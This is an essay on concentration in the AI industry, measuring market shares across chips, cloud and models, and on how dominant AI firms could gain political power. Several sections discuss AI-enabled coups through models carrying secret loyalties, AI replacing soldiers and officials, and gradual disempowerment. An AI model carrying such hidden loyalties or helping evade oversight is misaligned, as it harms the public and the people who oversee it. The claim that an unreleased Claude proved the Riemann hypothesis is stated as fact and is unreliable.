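Even if people could switch assistants freely, every assistant would still need a model, a data center full of chips and electricity. Akimitsu used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how concentrated these layers were in July 2026. Models and cloud computing were below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Several steps in making an AI chip were far above it.

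| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models on OpenRouter | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

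Akimitsu gives no concentration index for the application layer, which includes thousands of start-ups. But the market for consumer assistants is highly concentrated. The user shares that Sensor Tower reported for May 2026 imply an HHI of at least 3,000.

### From the data center to the mine

Cloud companies run the data centers where most developers train their models and serve customers. Moving to another cloud company is expensive but possible. Finding another supplier for the parts of an AI chip is much harder.

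An AI processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory supplies them faster by stacking memory chips beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, with shares of about 57, 22 and 21 percent, which give an HHI of 4,174. A new manufacturer would have to learn to stack chips with very few defects, because one bad chip can ruin the whole stack.

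The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit. Factories in Taiwan also make 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, so a war or a major earthquake there could interrupt chip production and packaging at once. To switch packaging companies, a chip designer would usually have to adapt the design and then find a company with enough spare capacity.

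Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. ASML and its suppliers spent decades developing the light source and mirrors, so even a well-funded competitor could not catch up quickly.

Concentration is harder to measure for the processors themselves. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, which would put the HHI at about 7,400 or more. That firm is Nvidia, but its share of the world's AI computing power must be lower, because Google's own chips provide almost a fifth of that power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 86 percent figure probably covers chips sold on the open market and leaves out most of those Google makes for itself.

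For minerals, Akimitsu treats each country as a single supplier. China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium. If ten companies of equal size produced that share, the HHI by company would be only about 980. They might compete hard on price, but the Chinese government could still stop them all from exporting. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

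A ban would do far more damage than a price rise. If gallium made up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1 percent, but without gallium the manufacturer couldn't make the chip.

Geology explains little of China's position. The country has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the cobalt. Many countries have aluminium ore, and gallium is a by-product of refining it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, so production was spread across several countries before it became concentrated. Extreme ultraviolet lithography never had a decentralized phase, because ASML has been the only supplier of the machines since they came into commercial use.

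Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steadily towards the raw materials, but copper mining is an exception, with an HHI of 1,206, about the same as model use. Electricity supply can delay a new data center even where many companies generate power, because a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

### Why estimates for models disagree

Estimates of concentration among model developers range from very low to very high, mainly because they count different things.

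| What the shares measure | Period | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 |
| Use on OpenRouter, by supplier | July 2026 | about 1,150 |
| Du's estimated market shares | early 2026 | 2,086 |
| American businesses' use through paid interfaces | 2025 | at least 2,580 |
| Frontier models released, by country | first seven months of 2026 | 5,539 |

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of use on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter attracts buyers who switch easily, and many of them choose cheap models. The figures exclude direct purchases from OpenAI or Anthropic, such as those a bank might make.

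The estimate that three providers serve about 88 percent of American businesses' use comes from a 2025 report on generative AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which Kostanyan cited for the World Economic Forum. Menlo did not report an HHI, but three equal shares totaling 88 percent give about 2,580, and any unequal split gives more. OpenRouter's figures show that many suppliers are available to a buyer who is willing to switch, but most American businesses use only a few, according to Menlo's figures.

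Du finds that the HHI fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and calls the market moderately concentrated. That label was correct under the old threshold for high concentration, 2,500, but the market is highly concentrated under the current threshold of 1,800. Du also suggests that the market is correcting itself, which would make antitrust action less urgent. But the decline has slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year to 204 in the last.

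Du's data are also weak. The paper's three datasets cover the prices, training costs and features of models, but not sales. Du acknowledges estimating market shares from proxies because transaction data were not available. The decline is plausible, since many strong competitors to OpenAI appeared after 2023, but the exact level is much less certain.

Akimitsu calculated the lowest and highest figures from Epoch AI's list of frontier models. Counting releases gives a model with hardly any users the same weight as one with a billion, so it makes the industry look more evenly divided than it is. Grouping the releases by country makes the industry look too concentrated, because most of the developers are in the United States or China.

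The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the last part of that rise is unreliable because the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which implies an index slightly above 4,000, so over half of the total increase came in 2026. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce the 2026 index, and three more models from the second-place country would lower it to 5,000.

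### Who owns the computing power

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. If the other four had equal shares, the five companies would add about 1,150 points to the HHI, and any other split would add more. Ownership of computing power is therefore much less concentrated than lithography or packaging, but it became more concentrated while new model developers entered the market.

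The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the hardware they used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures use in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By this measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and those for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap.

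Epoch AI estimates that all five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest goes to tasks such as choosing advertisements and running other companies' software. Google and Meta could move some of their chips from those tasks to AI research, while OpenAI would have to rent more.

These totals simplify legal ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits some chips to a technology company even if outside investors own part of the data center. Other chips are collateral for loans, so a lender could take them if the borrower failed.

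Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest sites.

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 and projects 141,000 in early 2028. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to compare it with the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and found that Horinger has about 7 percent as much computing power.

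China's main shortage is of advanced chips rather than data centers. Its data centers have more than 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That is over two-fifths of the American capacity, but China has far less than two-fifths of the American AI computing power. The comparison is rough because many data centers do no AI work.

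High-bandwidth memory is a large part of the problem. Under American export controls, Huawei cannot freely buy foreign memory or chip-making equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Each Huawei chip will still perform worse than Nvidia's. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models despite these limits.

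### Cloud companies and the developers they finance

Several companies that own the chips also own stakes in the developers that rent them. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, the Princeton researcher Kshirsagar describes Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, as coalitions in which the developer is the junior partner. The cloud company earns rent from the developer and gains if its stake rises in value. It can also see which customers' AI products are growing and offer its own versions.

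These investments can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company reports $8 billion in revenue, though no outside customer has paid for anything yet. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for such loops. Starting from 36 model developers, they used a language model to extract investments, supply deals and other ties among about 9,700 organisations. The resulting map can help researchers find circular financing, but it misses private deals and has the most detail on large developers, so it is better for showing who depends on whom than for calculating how much money circulates.

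Kshirsagar probably overstates how firmly each developer is tied to one cloud company. OpenAI now rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, a rival AI developer. Either could use one supplier's offer to bargain with another. Both are also looking into owning more of their computing power, but until they do, most of the alternatives belong to the five companies that own 71 percent of the chips.

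### Whether a bust would help the largest companies

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a railroad-style financial bust unless regulators act first. In 2025, he said that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025). That figure seems too high for chip ownership, since Epoch AI's total for five companies is 71 percent, but it is close to the three largest companies' share of cloud spending.

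Railway history supports part of the argument. American railroad construction reached nearly 5 percent of the economy in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). The bank Jay Cooke & Co. failed in 1873, and more than a hundred railroads went bankrupt (Tiarsmith, 2026). Another wave of failures followed in 1893. Alhambra Partners, an investment firm, estimates that about a quarter of all railroads went bankrupt each time. By the early 1900s, Kshirsagar writes, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

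Railroad consolidation took about thirty years and a second crash, however, and bankers led much of it. J.P. Morgan's group, for example, combined bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway. If an AI bust followed that pattern, the winners might include lenders and investment funds as well as Google or Microsoft.

The telecommunications crash of 2000 to 2003 is closer to what Wheeler fears. WorldCom and many smaller companies went bankrupt, and Verizon took over WorldCom's business within a few years. But the fibre-optic cables stayed useful for decades, and internet companies could use them no matter who owned them.

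Kshirsagar expects an AI crash to leave less behind, because AI chips lose most of their value in one to three years. A newcomer who bought old chips cheaply would have to compete with companies using much better ones. Kshirsagar thinks only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough steady income to keep replacing their chips. This may be too pessimistic about old hardware, since Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that opened in 2024. But old chips are easier to rent out while new ones are scarce, and a crash might end that scarcity.

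Other parts of a data center last longer than the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a one-gigawatt site costs about $41 billion, with roughly a third spent on buildings, land and power equipment. Because grid connections involve long waits, a bankrupt company's connected site could be worth more to a buyer than its chips. A large cloud company would be an obvious bidder, but so would any other company that needed power and could borrow.

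The largest companies are also less protected from a crash than they used to be. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five big owners to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They are relying more on leases, joint ventures and debt. Their existing businesses should still help them survive losses that would ruin a smaller data-center company, but they may have less money to spend on rivals.

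The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 has not yet tested Wheeler's argument. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Lower share prices make it harder for companies to raise money by selling shares, but rivals sell themselves cheaply only when they run short of cash. Anthropic had large cash reserves, and Hutcheson (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026) concluded from Anthropic's plans that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier developers' growth.

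Large companies were already absorbing smaller ones before chip stocks fell, through deals such as Microsoft's with Inflection and Nvidia's with Hugging Face. A bust would make such deals cheaper. It would also make regulators' decisions harder, because a smaller company might close if they blocked its purchase.

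## How market concentration could become political power

If a bust left only a few large AI companies, they could raise prices and turn customers away, but this would not by itself let them tell people what to do. ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, yet it cannot tax or arrest anyone, and it must obey the governments where it operates. Market concentration becomes power concentration only when courts, voters, rivals and employees can no longer stop the people in charge. A dominant AI company could help weaken these checks in three ways. It could use its profits to win favourable laws. It could become a supplier that governments and other firms cannot do without. Or its AI could replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.

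### Money and favourable rules

*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which a firm uses money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money. Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both more ability and more need to influence politics. A dominant firm will probably still exist in ten years, so an official can believe its hints about a future job. It also has more to lose if politicians turn against it.

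Suppose a law would add $1 billion a year to an industry's profits. A firm with 60 percent of the market can expect $600 million of that, so it has good reason to pay for the lobbying on its own. If a hundred equal firms shared the market, each could expect only $10 million and would rather let the others pay.

Zingales's most extreme case is the East India Company, founded in 1600 with a trading monopoly that was supposed to last 15 years. It kept at least part of the monopoly for 233 years by lobbying, paying bribes and lending the British Treasury £3.2 million. By 1764 it ruled Bengal. It raised taxes there after a drought, and more than 10 million people starved. The company could turn a trading monopoly into a government partly because it had an army, which no AI company has.

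The argument's weakest premise, when voters are paying attention, is that politicians give rich firms what they want. The 2026 American midterm elections tested this premise. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how AI investors and executives funded super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. The two leading networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to findings by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill, and he lost his primary.

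The groups did worse in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that a backlash from both parties had made them change tactics by late October. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Candidates win and lose for many reasons, so these results are weak evidence about what the money achieved, but they show that it could not guarantee friendly legislators.

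Zingales thinks corporations mostly exert political influence in quieter ways. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its revenue. A study he cites found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. He suggests judging corporate power by results, such as the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop an antitrust case against Google after its staff had concluded that the company broke the law.

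Results are a better test of Zingales's theory than spending, because he also treats low spending as a possible sign of great power, so almost any amount would fit. But Google's results are mixed. It lost a later case over its search monopoly in 2024, so if political influence explains the earlier decision, it delayed a loss by about a decade.

AIER, a free-market think tank, objects in a reply that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger of a government taking control of corporations. But Zingales does warn that a state can be too strong, and he hopes for a "goldilocks" balance in which neither side dominates. AI could upset that balance in favor of either side.

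### Dependence on one supplier

Korinek and Vipra consider what would happen if developers built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The market for AI models would then be the whole economy, and they expect that concentration in that market would give the companies controlling it unprecedented social and political power. Such a company might not need to lobby, because it could threaten to withhold a service that hospitals, banks and ministries depended on.

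This argument assumes that AI does most valuable work, that very few companies supply it, that customers have no adequate substitute, and that no government can force a supplier to keep serving them. The last two assumptions are the weakest at present. A ministry that lost its supplier could switch to a slightly weaker open-weight model, if it had the chips and could adapt its software. Governments can also pressure companies in their own territory.

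The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how strong that pressure can be. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. In August 2026 a judge in California called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

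The Pentagon could punish Anthropic without losing access to AI because it had other suppliers, including OpenAI. Competition protected the government from a company that might have cut it off, but it also meant that one company's refusal could not stop the government. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, its objections would have been much harder to override. More competition among developers therefore reduces the danger from companies but may increase the danger from governments.

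Countries that import their AI are in a weaker position. A European government cannot easily order an American company to keep serving it, and the US government could order the company to stop. Having several American suppliers would not help, because the US government could stop them all, as China did with its gallium exporters.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Even dictators depend on soldiers who obey and officials who keep the government running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could end this dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the government later adopts. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and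 weapons design.

The fewer people an illegal plan needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse or expose it. If a plan needs 100 people and each has a 2 percent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all of them go along is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or 82 percent. This calculation assumes that people decide independently. In reality, one refusal may lead to many, which gives plotters another reason to use AI instead of people.

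Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and having outsiders check them for secret loyalties. But a hundred copies of one model are likely to respond the same way, so they provide about as much protection as one cautious official. If a government used models from several independent developers, a plotter would have to corrupt or deceive all of them. Losing this protection is one of the clearest ways concentration among AI suppliers would increase the danger of a coup.

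The weakest premise is that AI could soon replace enough of the people a coup requires. Someone still has to occupy buildings and arrest people, and doing that without an army would take many more reliable autonomous weapons and robots than exist today. The Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons suggests this obstacle could shrink.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that needs no plot. States have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because states needed citizens' work, taxes and military service. If AI supplied all three, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies and governments that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. People might remain comfortable while losing their influence ("relative disempowerment"), or they might eventually be unable to afford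 basic needs ("absolute disempowerment").

The closest historical comparison is the rentier state, a government that lives on income such as oil revenue and can therefore depend less on its citizens. Such states often give their people little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive this kind of income.

This argument doesn't depend on market concentration. A thousand competing AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as one could, so breaking up the largest developers would not solve the problem. Concentration could make it worse, since a government that got most of its taxes from three companies would want to keep them happy.

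The argument depends on people failing to organise in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out protest, conflict and political backlash. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance. The 2026 elections support Jedlička so far, but voters still had leverage because they could strike and paid taxes. The objection would face a harder test once they had lost that leverage.

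### What restrained Bell and the electricity companies

Bell and the electricity holding companies were rich, and millions of people depended on them, yet the government regulated both and eventually broke up Bell and many of the holding companies. Zingales credits a series of American laws with curbing business power. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, made antitrust law easier to enforce in 1914, and acted against the holding companies in 1935.

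Those laws worked because several other checks were in place. Prosecutors and judges did not owe their positions to the companies. Members of Congress needed votes from the companies' customers. Competitors had reason to complain and could show regulators what had gone wrong. In radio, the Mutual network's difficulty in finding stations provided that evidence. The government used Bell's telephones, but Bell did not run the courts, collect taxes or command soldiers.

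AI could weaken each of these checks. A court case can take years, and a developer may have replaced the disputed product several times before the case ends. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, politicians will need ordinary citizens less. Competitors may prefer not to accuse a company that rents them models or chips. A government that relied on one company's AI for legal research would be using that AI to prepare any case against the company.

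AI could also help the people who enforce the law. An antitrust agency with a small staff could search millions of internal documents in days, and a citizen could get competent legal advice for little money. These benefits would be more dependable if the agency could choose among several models, or run one on its own computers.

### Expensive weapons and cheap ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the novelist George Orwell argued that the most urgent question about the atomic bomb was how difficult it was to make. He proposed that power tends to gather in a few hands when the dominant weapon is expensive or complicated, like a tank or a battleship, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, like a musket. Because only three or four countries could build atomic bombs, he expected a few giant states to dominate everyone who could not retaliate.

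Orwell admitted that his rule had exceptions, and decolonization was a large one. Most European colonies became independent in the few decades after he predicted that the bomb would make the outlook for subject peoples even more hopeless. The bomb was of little use for governing a city, and rebels could still get rifles. The cost of the most powerful weapon matters less if its owner cannot use it for the job.

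AI fits both halves of Orwell's rule that weapons that are expensive or difficult to make tend to favor despotism, while cheap and simple ones tend to favor ordinary people. Training a frontier model is expensive and difficult, but anyone can copy an open-weight model. Few can run one on a large scale, however, so open-weight models give individuals a capable tool that governments and large companies can use far more extensively.

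The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a similar contest on the internet in *The Quick vs. the Strong*. People with little power adopt new technology faster, but powerful organisations can do more with it once they adopt it. Political power could therefore decentralize first and then reconcentrate. Schneier points to governments that now use the internet for surveillance, censorship and propaganda.

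Orwell also imagined a bomb as cheap as a bicycle, which he thought might end the centralized police state or plunge the world back into barbarism. Widely available AI raises the same worry, since criminals and hostile states can download an open-weight model as easily as a small business can. Korinek and Vipra warn that open release, though good for competition, will no longer be feasible if models become dangerous enough. They add that competition itself may tempt developers to neglect safety.

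The severity of this danger depends partly on how quickly defenders can act. If Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity is right, a bank could use a new closed model to find and repair weaknesses for about half a year before criminals could download an open model equally good at exploiting them. Software companies can often meet that deadline, but half a year is much too short to prepare for a new disease.

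Rules meant to prevent misuse could entrench the largest developers. A safety test that cost $20 million would take about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million in the same period. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fear of losing control of AI could lead people to give up too much liberty, and that he worried about a few companies or people having control. In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) interprets this as a criticism of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more government regulation. Each man's position also partly suits his company, so it is better to judge their arguments than their motives.

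In July 2026, employees of AI companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. More than 1,300 people signed it. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that such an effort could make the leading developers indispensable to writing their own rules. Exempting small developers from expensive tests would spare them the cost but would not address Scott's objection. To address it, the government would need its own experts with enough computing power to test models themselves.

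### Models that stay inside companies

Developers could also gain power without selling anything. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

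OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. The account relies on anonymous sources and describes a debate, so it does not show what either company will decide. There is firmer evidence for the difference in ability, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

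Market shares cannot measure the power of a model that nobody outside the company can use. Suppose three developers have 50, 25 and 25 percent of sales, which gives an HHI of 3,750. The leader keeps its next model for its own research, and some of its customers leave, so the shares become 34, 33 and 33 percent. The index falls to about 3,330 and the market looks more competitive, even though the leader may be further ahead than before in AI research, hacking or military planning.

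Keeping such a model private prevents criminals from downloading it, but also prevents rivals, universities and most government agencies from testing it or preparing for what it can do. For now, employees provide some protection, as their willingness to talk to Mills shows. That protection would weaken if AI systems took over most of the research and only a few executives knew what those systems were doing.

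Regulators would learn more by tracking how much computing power each developer uses, how its best internal model performs on independent tests, and who may use that model and for what purpose. The tests would have to be compulsory, since Anthropic was able to redact much of METR's most informative evidence about the company's research.

### Whether to act before the market consolidates

Governments have sometimes acted successfully after an industry consolidated. Congress acted against the electricity holding companies after a few of them had gained control of most of the investor-owned industry. But the film studios kept their cinemas for 22 years, and Bell was not broken up until 71 years after it first promised to open its lines. Delay did harm in those industries, but it did not make the government less able to act. Delay with AI might weaken the government's ability to act, if companies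 or officials used the time to escape the checks on them.

Korinek and Vipra think remedies applied after the fact are often weaker in digital markets. By the time a regulator undoes a merger, for example, the buyer may already have the other company's secrets. The European Union's Digital Markets Act covers a company only after it has met the criteria for three years, a long time in a market where the leading models change every few months. In December 2026, Google was still appealing a 2024 US ruling.

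Early rules can also help close an industry, as they did when regulators gave college radio stations poor frequencies and kept new telephone companies out of small towns. Regulators who act early also know less about what the dangers are. Rules written in 2023, for example, might have been designed around OpenAI's lead, which soon shrank.

The best time to act depends on the rule. Korinek and Vipra, drawing a comparison with public utilities, suggest requiring developers to serve all customers on equal terms. This requirement can wait longer than most measures because it does not require anyone to undo a merger or rebuild a product. Common-carriage rules worked on Bell when it was already a monopoly. But an access rule that applies only to products on sale would not cover a model that a company keeps for itself.

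Separating the layers of the AI industry, for example by stopping cloud companies from owning AI developers, becomes harder each year as the companies sign contracts and build data centers together. But separating them too broadly now could weaken competition in chips, because owning several layers has helped Google produce an alternative to Nvidia's. A later break-up would be easier than Bell's in one respect, because a court could give every successor company a full copy of the model's weights. It would still have to divide the chips and the staff.

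An early start matters less for public computing, because chips lose most of their value within a few years and the government would have to keep replacing them. Lovén argues that public computing, open weights and national AI programmes each move the risk of capture elsewhere. National programmes, for instance, tend to become dependent on favoured domestic suppliers. Lovén also warns that adopting only some of these measures can be worse than adopting none, because powerful firms exploit whatever is missing. This argument is theoretical and has no measured case behind it, but it is a good reason to decide who may use a public data center before buying the chips.

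The case for acting early is strongest for limits on the government's own use of AI. Politicians who are unsure who will win the next election have a reason to restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons, since their opponents may soon control these tools. Once a government relies on them to stay in power, it has little reason to give them up. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the terms of a contract, and a competitor could accept terms that Anthropic would not. A law, however, would bind the government whichever company it chose.

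The main objection is that rival countries might not accept the same limits and could gain a military advantage. This applies much less to policing and domestic surveillance, where a legislature could set strict limits without weakening defence against foreign armies.
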